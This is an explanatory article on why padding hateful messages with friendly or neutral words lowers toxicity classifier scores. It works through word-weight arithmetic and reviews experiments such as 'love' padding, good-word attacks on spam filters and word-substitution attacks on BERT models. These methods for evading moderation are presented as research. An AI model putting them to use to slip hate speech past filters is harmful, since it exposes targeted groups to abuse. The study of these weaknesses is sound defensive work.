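# Why adding positive words can stop a toxicity classifier from flagging hate

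## What does a toxicity classifier do?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be hostile or abusive. News sites, game platforms and social networks use these programs because their users write more than human moderators could read. The best-known one is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

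Many toxicity classifiers tend to give a hateful message a lower toxicity score when someone adds friendly or merely irrelevant words to it. The score sometimes falls so far that the message passes as harmless, even though the hateful part is unchanged. Explaining how this can happen requires knowing where the score comes from and what a website does with it.

### From text to action

Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes each step that Talk, the Coral project's comment software for news organisations, takes when a reader submits a comment. Talk sends the text to Perspective, which returns a score between 0 and 1. A text counts as flagged if it scores above a threshold, set to 0.8 by default. If the comment scores below the threshold, Talk publishes it immediately. If it scores above, Talk warns the writer that the comment may be toxic and offers a chance to edit it. Talk publishes the revised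 version if it scores below the threshold. Otherwise it goes to a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. Writers therefore learn straight away that their score was too high, and they can change the wording without changing the message.

Other sites use the score differently. A Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse suggests thresholds of about 0.85 for warning people as they type and about 0.9 for alerting moderators to a published post. The gaming platform FACEIT used the score to issue warnings and bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator, while the New York Times approved the comments most likely to pass a manual review, as Jigsaw reported. The right threshold depends partly on staff. ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes copied from Perspective's documentation, gives the example of a small team that publishes everything below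 0.9 and holds the rest. A publisher with many moderators might focus on comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's prediction is uncertain. Perspective's makers at Conversation AI advised against fully automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

On a very large platform, the order of the scores can matter more than any threshold. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, which is good enough for reviewers to start with the highest scores and work down. But reviewers will miss a hateful message if its score is so low that they run out of time before reaching it.

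Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's scores correspond neither to agreement among raters nor to severity, although its documentation can be read as saying that a score of 0.9 predicts that nine in ten people would call the comment toxic. They add that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. They also say that researchers mostly chose thresholds study by study and often did not report them. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning, but it matters if a site flags comments that score 0.8 or higher.

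### Toxicity, hate speech and offensive language

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech is narrower. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. The protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation. "You make me sick", addressed to one person for reasons unrelated to a protected group, is toxic by Perspective's definition, but *HateCheck* lists it as not hateful.

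Language can be offensive without being hateful, since a swear word need not attack anybody. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a common curse word to a few friendly sentences and scored them with Perspective. The toxicity score of "Food is amazing" rose from 0.02 to 0.68, and that of "I love you" rose from 0.02 to 0.77. They argued that toxicity, as Perspective then measured it, was not the same as hate speech. One word can also change a score greatly even when the attitude behind the sentence stays the same.

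Lists of bad words do not separate hate speech from offensive language. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) gathered tweets that contained terms from a hate speech lexicon and paid raters to sort nearly 25,000 of them. The raters labeled only 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive language. Telling the two apart is still difficult. Among the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues examined, 38% of those in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but not hateful.

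### One label for the whole message

Apart from word lists, most classifiers learn from examples. People label a large number of messages, and training then adjusts the model until its outputs are close to those labels. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, three to ten people rated each comment in a data set that Jigsaw published, and the aim was to predict how likely an individual is to find a comment toxic. Davidson and colleagues had at least three people label each tweet and used the majority's label.

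In both cases the label applies to the whole message. Suppose a rater marks "Lovely weather today, and you are an idiot" as toxic. A person can see that the last four words make it toxic, but the label does not record that. From this one example, a model has as much reason to connect toxicity with "weather" as with "idiot". It can learn the difference only from thousands of other messages, where "idiot" appears mostly in toxic messages and "weather" mostly in harmless ones.

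A toxicity classifier learns whatever patterns its training data contains, including ones unrelated to hostility. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users of an early Perspective model encountered false alarms on comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. An audit of the training data found that most comments containing such words were labeled toxic, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A classifier can also learn to treat words that occur mainly in friendly messages as signs that a comment is harmless.

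To supply the missing information, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. When most raters found a post hateful or offensive, the researchers asked annotators to highlight the words that justified that label. Annotators highlighted an average of 5.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) in hateful posts, while posts in the whole collection averaged 23.4 tokens. Roughly three quarters of a hateful post was therefore not the reason for its label. None of the four earlier datasets in their comparison had such highlights, and in January 2026 *X-MuTeST* still described them as scarce, even for English.

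More highlighting would help only up to a point, because people disagree about which words to highlight as well as about the labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement among *HateXplain*'s annotators of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model can also label a post correctly while relying on different words from those the human annotator chose, as several models did for one hateful post that Mathew and colleagues analysed. A test that checks only the label would mark all of those answers correct.

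### The families of models

The oldest learned classifiers work from word counts and short word sequences. Davidson and colleagues built one that assigned a weight to each single word, word pair and word triple, and to a few other features such as the length of the tweet.

Character models use short runs of letters instead. Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt one that was first designed to find personal attacks on Wikipedia. It used runs of one to five characters, so a misspelt insult still shared many features with the correct spelling.

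Recurrent networks process a message word by word and keep a running summary of the earlier words. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters to each short stretch of text. Some hate speech classifiers combine the two.

A transformer's representation of each word depends on all the other words in the text. Developers usually take a transformer already trained on a large body of ordinary writing and train it further on labelled messages, as Röttger and colleagues did with the model BERT.

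Large language models can classify toxic comments from written instructions, without a training set of labelled comments for the task. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tests this with policies that include a permissive one, which removes only explicit dehumanisation, and a strict one, which removes anything that might offend. The model must answer with the single word REMOVE or ALLOW. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) also tests models with the full text of a policy in the prompt. A one-word answer gives no score to compare with a threshold, so an added word has a visible effect only if it changes the verdict.

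### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a hostile text that it does not flag, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless text that it does. Take 1,000 comments of which 50 are hostile, and a classifier that flags 60 of them, 40 rightly. It has made 10 misses and 20 false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are hostile, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hostile comments that the classifier flags, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

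F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy would be a poor measure of this classifier, because the classifier labels 97% of the comments correctly and a program that never flagged anything would label 95% correctly.

If the writers of the hostile comments add some harmless words and 10 of the 40 flagged ones fall below the threshold, recall drops from 0.80 to 0.60 and precision from 0.67 to 0.60. The flip rate, the share of flagged texts that are no longer flagged after a change, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. A site could lower its threshold to catch these comments again, but it would flag more harmless ones too. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of eight languages, even on ordinary tweets that nobody had altered for the test.

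A classifier can also score well overall but badly on the class that matters. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.90 across all three of their categories, but on hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Scores on one dataset do not carry over well to another. Gröndahl and colleagues trained four kinds of model, from character-based models to recurrent networks, on the same Wikipedia comments, and all four scored between 0.85 and 0.87 (F1 averaged over the hostile and harmless classes). When they tested one of the Wikipedia-trained character models on tweets about refugees and Muslims, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.24. They concluded that the training data and labelling criteria mattered more than the model's design. Their comparison predates the use of BERT and large language models for this task, so it does not show whether the same is true of those models.

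### Two meanings of context

Researchers often say that classifiers lack context, and they may mean either of two things. One is the conversation around a message, meaning who wrote it, to whom, and in reply to what. "You're finished" can be a threat from a stranger or a joke between friends playing a board game. Perspective, like most classifiers of its time, scored each text on its own, and *HateCheck* leaves out cases that depend on the conversation. However, a group from Jigsaw and the Athens University of Economics and Business built a dataset, described by Perspective API, in which raters could see the previous comment.

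A good toxicity classifier must account for the words around a hostile phrase, since "I don't hate you" contains "hate you" but means the opposite. However, nearby words may also affect its output when they don't change what the hostile ones mean.

The sentence "I hate you" is toxic, but it isn't hate speech because it is aimed at a person rather than a protected group. If someone adds the word "love" at the end, a reader may find it odd or sarcastic, but the message is still hostile. Padding means words or sentences that someone adds to a hostile message without changing its meaning. A classifier that tracked meaning would give the sentence much the same score with or without padding. If the score instead dropped from 0.85 to 0.70 (invented figures), the padded sentence would be posted immediately under Talk's default threshold, whereas the original would have brought its writer a warning,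 and a moderator's review if the writer left it unchanged.

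## Why can a friendly word cancel a hateful one?

The simplest learned toxicity classifiers give each word a number and base a message's score on the total. Words that appear mostly in hostile messages get positive numbers and words that appear mostly in harmless ones get negative numbers, so a friendly word can cancel a hateful one. More complex models don't have to work this way, but they can learn to behave as if they did.

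### Adding up the words

Davidson and colleagues' classifier used logistic regression. This method starts from a fixed number b, the bias, and adds a weight w for each word in the message. It then converts the total, z, into a probability:

z = b + w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe z as the weighted sum of the evidence for a class. A positive weight is evidence for the class (here, toxicity) and a negative weight is evidence against it. The total can be any number, so the second formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, the usual dividing line between the two classes.

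Take an invented classifier with a bias of −1 and weights of 0 for "I", 2.5 for "hate" and 0.5 for "you". For "I hate you" it computes:

z = −1 + 0 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88

Now someone adds "love", which has a weight of −2.5:

z = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(0.5)) ≈ 0.38

The word "hate" still contributes 2.5. The score fell because the model treats "love" as evidence that the text is harmless, an effect called offsetting. Milder words can do the same in larger numbers. If each added word has a weight of −0.4, five of them bring z to 0, which is a probability of 0.5, and a sixth lowers the probability to 0.40. On a site that uses Talk's default threshold of 0.8, two would be enough to avoid a flag.

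The total z is also the logarithm of the odds that the message is toxic. At z = 2 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and adding "love" multiplies them by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, whatever else the message contains. The effect on the probability is smaller when the message is very hostile. A message with z = 6 scores 0.998, and one "love" lowers the score only to 0.97, so it would take three to bring it below 0.5.

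This classifier also ignores word order, so "I hate you love" and "I love you hate" get the same score. Developers can add weights for word pairs, as Davidson and colleagues did, and a negative weight for "don't hate" would help with negation. But positive words can still offset hateful ones. Adding "love" to the end of "I hate you" doesn't change the weight of "hate you", but it adds the weights of "love" and the new pair "you love" to the same total.

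### Where the weights come from

An older method, Naive Bayes, calculates the weights directly from word frequencies. It starts with the share of training messages that are toxic and asks, for each word in a new message, how much more common the word is in toxic messages than in harmless ones. It is "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, the words occur independently of one another. Bayes' rule then gives the odds as a product:

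P(toxic | words) / P(harmless | words) = P(toxic) / P(harmless) × the product of P(word | toxic) / P(word | harmless) over all the words

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

z = ln [P(toxic) / P(harmless)] + the sum of ln [P(word | toxic) / P(word | harmless)]

The first term is the bias, and each other term is one word's weight. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) gives Naive Bayes in this form, and *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) shows that converting the sum back to a probability yields the logistic regression formula.

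The invented weights above could therefore have come from word counts. If "hate" makes up 122 of every 100,000 words in toxic messages and 10 of every 100,000 in harmless ones, its weight is ln 12.2, or 2.5. If these frequencies are reversed for "love", its weight is −2.5. A word equally common in both has a weight of ln 1, or 0. The bias of −1 corresponds to a training set in which 27% of the messages are toxic.

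A word that never occurs in the toxic messages has a ratio of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so one such word would reduce any message's estimated probability of being toxic to 0. The common remedy is to add 1 to every count, as Singh (2024) explains in *Natural Language Processing*. This makes the weight finite, but it can still be large. If both classes contain about the same number of words, a word with 50 harmless uses and no toxic ones gets a weight of about ln (1/51), or −3.9, which is more than enough to offset "hate".

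Even words with no friendly meaning tend to have slightly negative weights. Suppose that abusive terms make up 5% of the words in toxic messages and none of the words in harmless ones. All other words then make up 95% of the toxic text and 100% of the harmless text. If each of them is rarer in toxic text by the same proportion, each has a weight of ln 0.95, or about −0.05. Adding one such word barely changes the score, but adding about 40 would lower the score of "I hate you" from 0.88 to 0.5. More generally, in Naive Bayes, words drawn at random from the harmless messages have a negative weight on average, unless the two classes use words with identical frequencies.

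### Why training makes friendly words negative

Logistic regression finds its weights by trial and correction. It scores a training message, compares the score with the label, and changes the weight of every word in the message in proportion to the difference:

change in weight = step size × (label − score)

The label is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. With a step size of 0.1, a harmless message containing "love" that scores 0.30 would lower the weight of "love" by 0.03, and a toxic one that scores 0.88 would raise it by 0.012. Because "love" occurs in many more harmless messages than toxic ones, the decreases outweigh the increases until its weight is well below zero.

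The changes cancel out when the average score of the training messages that contain "love" equals the share of them that are toxic. If 5% are toxic, their average score will be 5%, unless the developers have added a penalty for large weights, as they often do. The negative weight makes scores more accurate on the training data, but it wrongly lowers the score of a hostile message when someone adds "love" to it, which few of the writers in the training data had any reason to do.

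Google found that an early Perspective model raised false alarms on identity terms. This is the reverse of offsetting, because the model treated harmless words as evidence of toxicity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) still describes such false alarms as a frequent fault of toxicity classifiers.

Gröndahl and colleagues tested a neural network trained on a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. The network replaced every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, and had learned to associate that marker with harmless tweets. It correctly labelled 89% of offensive but non-hateful tweets as not hateful, far more than the other models did. But over 40% of the words in an average test tweet were outside its vocabulary, and the researchers concluded that its apparent success came only from its small vocabulary.

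### Dilution

Adding neutral words to the invented classifier changes nothing, because their weights are 0, but it does matter in a model that averages its words. For example, Badjatiya and colleagues described a hate speech classifier that averaged each tweet's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and passed the result to a set of decision trees. Gröndahl and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement reported for this design and left the averaging step out of their tests, so their results do not show how the design responds to added words.

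An averaging version of the invented classifier could use the same word weights in this formula:

z = −1 + 4 × (mean weight of the words)

The three words of "I hate you" have a mean weight of 1, so z is 3 and the probability is 0.95. Adding nine neutral words spreads the same total weight of 3 over twelve words, which lowers the mean to 0.25, z to 0, and the probability to exactly 0.5. A tenth neutral word lowers the probability to 0.48. The score falls through dilution, meaning that the hostile part has become a smaller share of the whole.

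| Text | Score when weights are summed | Score when weights are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| with 1 neutral word | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| with 9 neutral words | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| with 10 neutral words | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| with "love" | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the averaging model, "love" lowers the score through both dilution and its negative weight. Dilution alone, which any neutral word would cause, reduces z from 3 to 2, and the negative weight reduces it by another 2.5.

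Dilution can lower the score only so far. However many neutral words someone adds, the mean weight never falls below 0, so z stays above −1 and the probability stays above 0.27. Offsetting has no such limit, because words with negative weights can push a summed score as close to 0 as the writer likes. A long passage of ordinary words can lower the score either by diluting the hostile part or by adding up many small negative weights, and you can't tell which from a single test with a longer message.

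### Correlations between single words and labels

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a general account of how such correlations get into training data. They define a competency problem as a language task in which no single word gives any information about the label. If there were two equally likely labels, each word would appear equally often with both. They argue that understanding language is such a task, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative review, after a negation or as sarcasm, and does not judge the review by that word alone.

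Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as a kind of filtering. Imagine that someone draws texts from an ideal collection. Whenever a particular word appears with the label that people would not expect, they discard the text with probability r and draw again. Among the remaining texts that contain the word, the share with the expected label is:

P(expected label | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

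With no filtering, r is 0 and the share is 0.5. As r approaches 1, the share does too. The weight of −2.5 for "love" would correspond to an r of about 0.92, as if 92% of the hostile messages containing "love" had been filtered out. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result is a reasonable approximation, not that people actually build datasets this way.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 1 / (2 − r) and the larger sample only makes it more certain. For a word that occurs with the expected label 60% of the time, the statistic they use to detect such correlations is 2 after 100 occurrences and 20 after 10,000. A correlation that could be due to chance in a small dataset is therefore unmistakable in a large one. They applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts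 it or does neither. Even with a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, they found a very large number of words correlated with a label.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that these correlations can arise without anyone being biased. In his example, reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, so "pizza" predicts a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Both words are correlated with the label, but only "amazing" affects it. He concluded that nearly every word will be correlated with some label, and that deciding which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task.

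By that test, "love" is harder to classify than "pizza". The classifier should lower its score when "love" replaces "hate" in "I hate you", because the message becomes friendly, but not when "love" is added to the end, because the message is still hostile. An additive model has only one weight for the word, so a negative weight lowers the score in both cases. With a weight of 0 for "love", the invented classifier would get both right. "I love you" would score 0.38 because "hate" is gone, and "I hate you love" would stay at 0.88. Training still makes the weight negative because that brings the scores closer to the training labels.

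Balancing the training data so that each word appears equally often with each label is not enough to solve this problem. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) illustrate why with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing every combination of words would leave the model nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that many correlations are useful defaults when the context is unclear. A toxicity classifier with no reason to connect "idiot" with hostility would avoid this kind of error but would not be very useful.

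Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is useful if the aim is only to sort movie reviews. Relying on this kind of correlation is riskier in moderation, because "love" is linked to harmless messages only as long as people who write hateful ones don't add the word to them.

### Why transformers can learn the same shortcut

A transformer can represent "love" differently in "I love you" and "I hate you love", so it could learn to lower the toxicity score for the first and ignore the word in the second. But it may not learn this if hardly any hateful messages in the training data contain friendly padding. On such data, a model that treats "love" as a sign of harmlessness makes nearly the same predictions as one that tracks who is attacking whom. Training only compares predictions with labels, so it barely favors one model over the other.

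The last step of a typical transformer classifier is also additive. The earlier layers turn the message into a list of numerical features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and converts the total to a probability. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that this kind of output layer is logistic regression applied to the network's internal features instead of the original ones. If one of those internal features responds to friendly language and has a negative weight, a friendly word can offset a hateful one in this layer.

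Something like dilution can also happen in a transformer. At each step, the model divides a fixed amount of attention among the words, so added words can draw some away from the hostile ones. But it can also learn to give irrelevant words almost no attention. The design therefore allows both effects but doesn't guarantee either, and only experiments can show whether a particular model has them.

Gardner and colleagues tested how two transformers, ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, respond to single words. RTE is a much smaller dataset for a similar task, and neither task involves toxicity. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly correlated with it and the 50 least correlated, fed them to the model one at a time, and compared the probabilities it gave to that label. On SNLI, the probability was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly correlated words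 than for the least correlated ones, depending on the label. On RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points. Some of the words were as ordinary as "for", "to" and "near". The researchers caution that a single word is a very unnatural input, and that the models may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers on two datasets: Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. They used access to the models' internals to find small word substitutions that changed the label. In one example, a model correctly labelled "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but labelled it non-toxic when "terms" replaced "observations". The insult remained, so the label had depended partly on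 a word unrelated to it. The attack succeeded on between 33% and 69% of texts, depending on the model and dataset. These results show that harmless words can determine how a transformer classifies a text, although the researchers searched for the worst substitutions and did not test added words.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also looked for the parts of the network responsible. An attention head is a component that determines how much each word's representation draws on the other words, and each of these models has 144. Switching off a single head in the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw comments reduced its accuracy on unaltered text from 80% to 68%. Switching off the same head raised its accuracy on the successfully altered texts by 70 percentage points, from almost zero. In the ToxiGen models, switching off the most important head reduced accuracy on unaltered text by only about half a percentage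 point. The researchers suggest that the Jigsaw models rely so heavily on one head because individual words predict toxicity better in Jigsaw comments. That is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the experiment does not isolate this one.

Researchers still largely have to guess why classifiers learn the shortcut when a better rule is available. Gröndahl and colleagues inferred that their neural networks had learned features similar to short word sequences, because the networks scored about as well as much simpler models. Similar scores are only weak evidence that the models work the same way, and Gröndahl and colleagues did not examine the features directly. Gardner and colleagues suggest that learning algorithms may prefer simple rules whose answers seldom change when one word changes, because training sets contain few pairs of texts that differ by a single word and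 have different labels. Their suggestion fits cases where a classifier misses a "not" better than it fits padding, because adding friendly words to a hateful text should not change its label.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) says that transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa achieve impressive results on many datasets, but that context-dependent toxicity is still very difficult to identify. Both can be true if most messages in those datasets are easy to label from the words they contain.

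### Prevalence and presence

Gröndahl and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than any particular set of weights. They say that classifiers decide by prevalence, meaning which class the text as a whole resembles more. Whether a text is hateful is instead a matter of presence, because one hateful sentence is enough, however much harmless text surrounds it. A hateful message therefore generally stays hateful when ordinary material is added, even though adding hateful material to an ordinary message makes it hateful.

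Many other tasks lack this asymmetry. Jurafsky and Martin work through a movie review that calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music. Their classifier adds up the evidence on both sides and gives the review a 0.70 probability of being positive. This makes sense for a mixed review because the reviewer's overall opinion is a balance of praise and criticism, whereas compliments that follow a threat don't offset it.

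Writers' goals are also asymmetric. Fleshman and colleagues, who study malicious software and spam, note that people who write malicious programs want a detector to classify their programs as harmless, while people who write harmless programs don't want theirs classified as malicious. Malware writers can often add unused material to a file without affecting what the program does. Spammers had found the same weakness earlier, and researchers were writing about "good word attacks" on spam filters by 2005. Gröndahl and colleagues remarked that the hate speech literature had so far neglected the parallel. They chose "love" for their own experiments because they expected it to be negatively correlated with hate speech, and they took the resulting drops in performance as support for this.

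Adding enough text typical of one class cannot force every classifier to predict that class, although Gröndahl and colleagues write that in principle it can. Their claim holds for the summed score in the invented example if the added words have negative weights, and for the averaged score if the threshold is above the score's lower limit. But a program that flags any message containing a listed word is also a classifier, and it will still flag that message however much text is added. Gröndahl and colleagues recognise this themselves when they suggest returning to keyword methods, which look only for signs of hate and ignore everything else. "Prevalence" is also a loose description of the summed model, where one word with a large weight can outweigh many words with small ones.

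One proposal is to treat hate speech detection as a search for certain features instead of a choice between two classes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, which identifies internal features of a language model that are active much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones. It uses the activity of these features directly to flag new text, so each flag can be traced to a particular feature and place in the message. Friendly features have no negative weight in this rule. However, the features come from a model that reads words in context, so added text could in principle weaken them before the rule is applied. Developers of additive classifiers can address the problem more directly by removing the negative weights.

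Flagging every message that contains hateful text would produce mistakes, because some added words change what a message means, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. Gröndahl and colleagues first write, more carefully, that adding harmless material "may not" change the status of hate speech, and later that it "should not". A classifier that always followed the second version would flag someone who quotes abuse to report it, as well as the person who wrote it.

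## What happened when researchers added positive words?

Between 2005 and 2025, several groups of researchers added harmless words to spam, hate speech and insults, then checked whether classifiers that had caught the originals still caught the padded versions. Most of the classifiers missed far more messages once enough words were added, though the number needed ranged from one to more than a thousand. A few classifiers hardly reacted. The experiments tested older designs (word-weight models, early neural networks and small transformers), and some of the conclusions hold only for those designs.

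### Spam filters

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters that add up word weights, one using Naive Bayes and the other using logistic regression, which they called "maximum entropy". They trained both on about 500,000 emails that volunteer Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later emails sent to different users. To make the filters comparable, they set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate email.

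They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. The number depended heavily on how the spammer chose the words.

| Words added | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| The most frequent English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words far more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
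| Words found by sending test emails to the filter | 29 to 59 | 9 to 20 |

Adding random dictionary words to an email made it look more like spam. Lowd and Meek explain that most email was spam by 2004 and that many spam messages contained random words, so the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) summarised the experiment as showing that adding random or common words was ineffective against Naive Bayes. This is right about random words and nearly right about common ones, since few spammers would want to add 900 words to an advertisement. But well-chosen words were effective, and 112 were enough.

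Logistic regression missed 31% less ordinary spam than Naive Bayes, but it was easier to fool with test emails. It was more accurate partly because it gave some words very large weights. The word with the most negative weight supplied 63% of the total weight needed to get a typical blocked email through, compared with 13% for Naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained logistic regression with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than Naive Bayes.

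The figures in the table were calculated from the weights. In a separate trial, the researchers altered the spam itself, adding up to 100 words to each message from a list they had compiled with test emails. They stopped as soon as the message got through. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% to 87% less spam, depending on the list, and logistic regression blocked over 99% less. Retraining the filters on altered spam reversed nearly all of this loss.

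### Seven hate speech classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same idea on hate speech in 2018. They rebuilt seven combinations of model and dataset from four earlier papers and appended 10 to 50 random words to every hateful text in the test data. In one version, they drew the words from the 1,000 most common in a large collection of books, leaving out function words such as "the". In the other, they used common words from the harmless messages in the model's own training data. An outsider would have to know or guess those words.

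The table gives the F1 score on the hateful class alone, so the starting scores are lower than averages over both classes.

| Model | Data | No padding | Common words | Words from harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Character neural network | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
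| Convolutional-recurrent network | racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | Davidson and colleagues' tweets, two classes | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Word logistic regression | Davidson and colleagues' tweets, three classes | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Because the researchers altered only hateful texts, the number of false alarms stayed the same and the whole fall in F1 comes from extra misses. If r is recall and f is the number of false alarms per hateful text, then:

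F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

Suppose the recurrent network's precision and recall were both 0.70 before padding, which means it produced 0.3 false positives for every hateful tweet in the data. If padding didn't change that ratio, an F1 of 0.27 corresponds to a recall of about 0.20, and an F1 of 0.15 to a recall of about 0.11. The network would have gone from catching seven in ten hateful tweets to catching one or two. Under the same assumptions of equal precision and recall before padding and an unchanged false positive ratio, the character logistic regression's recall would have dropped from 0.75 to about 0.40.

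Words from the harmless messages lowered every score more than common words did, although for the character models the difference was only 0.01 or 0.02. Both versions added the same amount of padding, so offsetting explains the difference more easily than dilution does. The fall caused by common words is harder to interpret. The average tweet in these datasets had about 20 words, so 30 added words would make up 60% of the padded text. That is enough for strong dilution, but 30 words with small negative weights could have lowered the scores as much.

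Both the design and the training data affected how well a model resisted added words. On the racist and sexist tweets, the convolutional-recurrent network kept an F1 of 0.64 when common words were added, while the recurrent network dropped to 0.27. But the same convolutional-recurrent design dropped to 0.18 when trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims. That dataset had only 414 hateful tweets, and the model's small vocabulary probably lacked some of the common words. Those missing words would have made the model more likely to classify a tweet as harmless.

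### The classifier that barely changed

The exception was Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression, which chooses between hate speech, offensive language and neither. Gröndahl and colleagues attributed its resistance to the labels. Most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive, and ordinary words are poor evidence that a tweet is offensive, so the added words did little to move a tweet from the hate speech class to the offensive one.

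The results for the two-class version of the same tweets fit this explanation. In that version, the offensive and harmless tweets formed a single class, and adding common words reduced the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.04. However, that model was a neural network, so the type of model had changed along with the labels. The researchers did not try adding words with a logistic regression trained on the merged classes, which would have been a more direct test.

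The three-class model resisted padding, but it wasn't a good classifier. Even on unaltered tweets, its F1 for hate speech was only 0.50, lower than that of five of the other six models.

In *Hate Speech Detection*, a master's thesis from the same project, Pajola (2018) looked for a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to added words. He trained classifiers made of 100 small decision trees on the Wikipedia comments and varied the depth of the trees from one level to five. The deeper trees did better on unaltered comments, but their performance fell more when he appended common words. The added words had no effect on the shallowest trees, which were the least accurate.

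Lowd and Meek found something similar with spam filters, where the more accurate filter depended on larger weights. But a more accurate model isn't always less resistant to padding. On the racist and sexist tweets, the convolutional-recurrent network did better than the recurrent one both before and after padding.

### What the "love" experiment measured

Popular accounts of the 2018 paper focus on the word "love". Aalto University's news item announcing the study, *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for 'love'*, gives the example of "I hate you", which was classified as non-hateful when changed to "Ihateyou love". The researchers both removed the spaces between the original words and added "love". They made the same two changes in the experiment on the seven models, so its result does not isolate the effect of adding the word.

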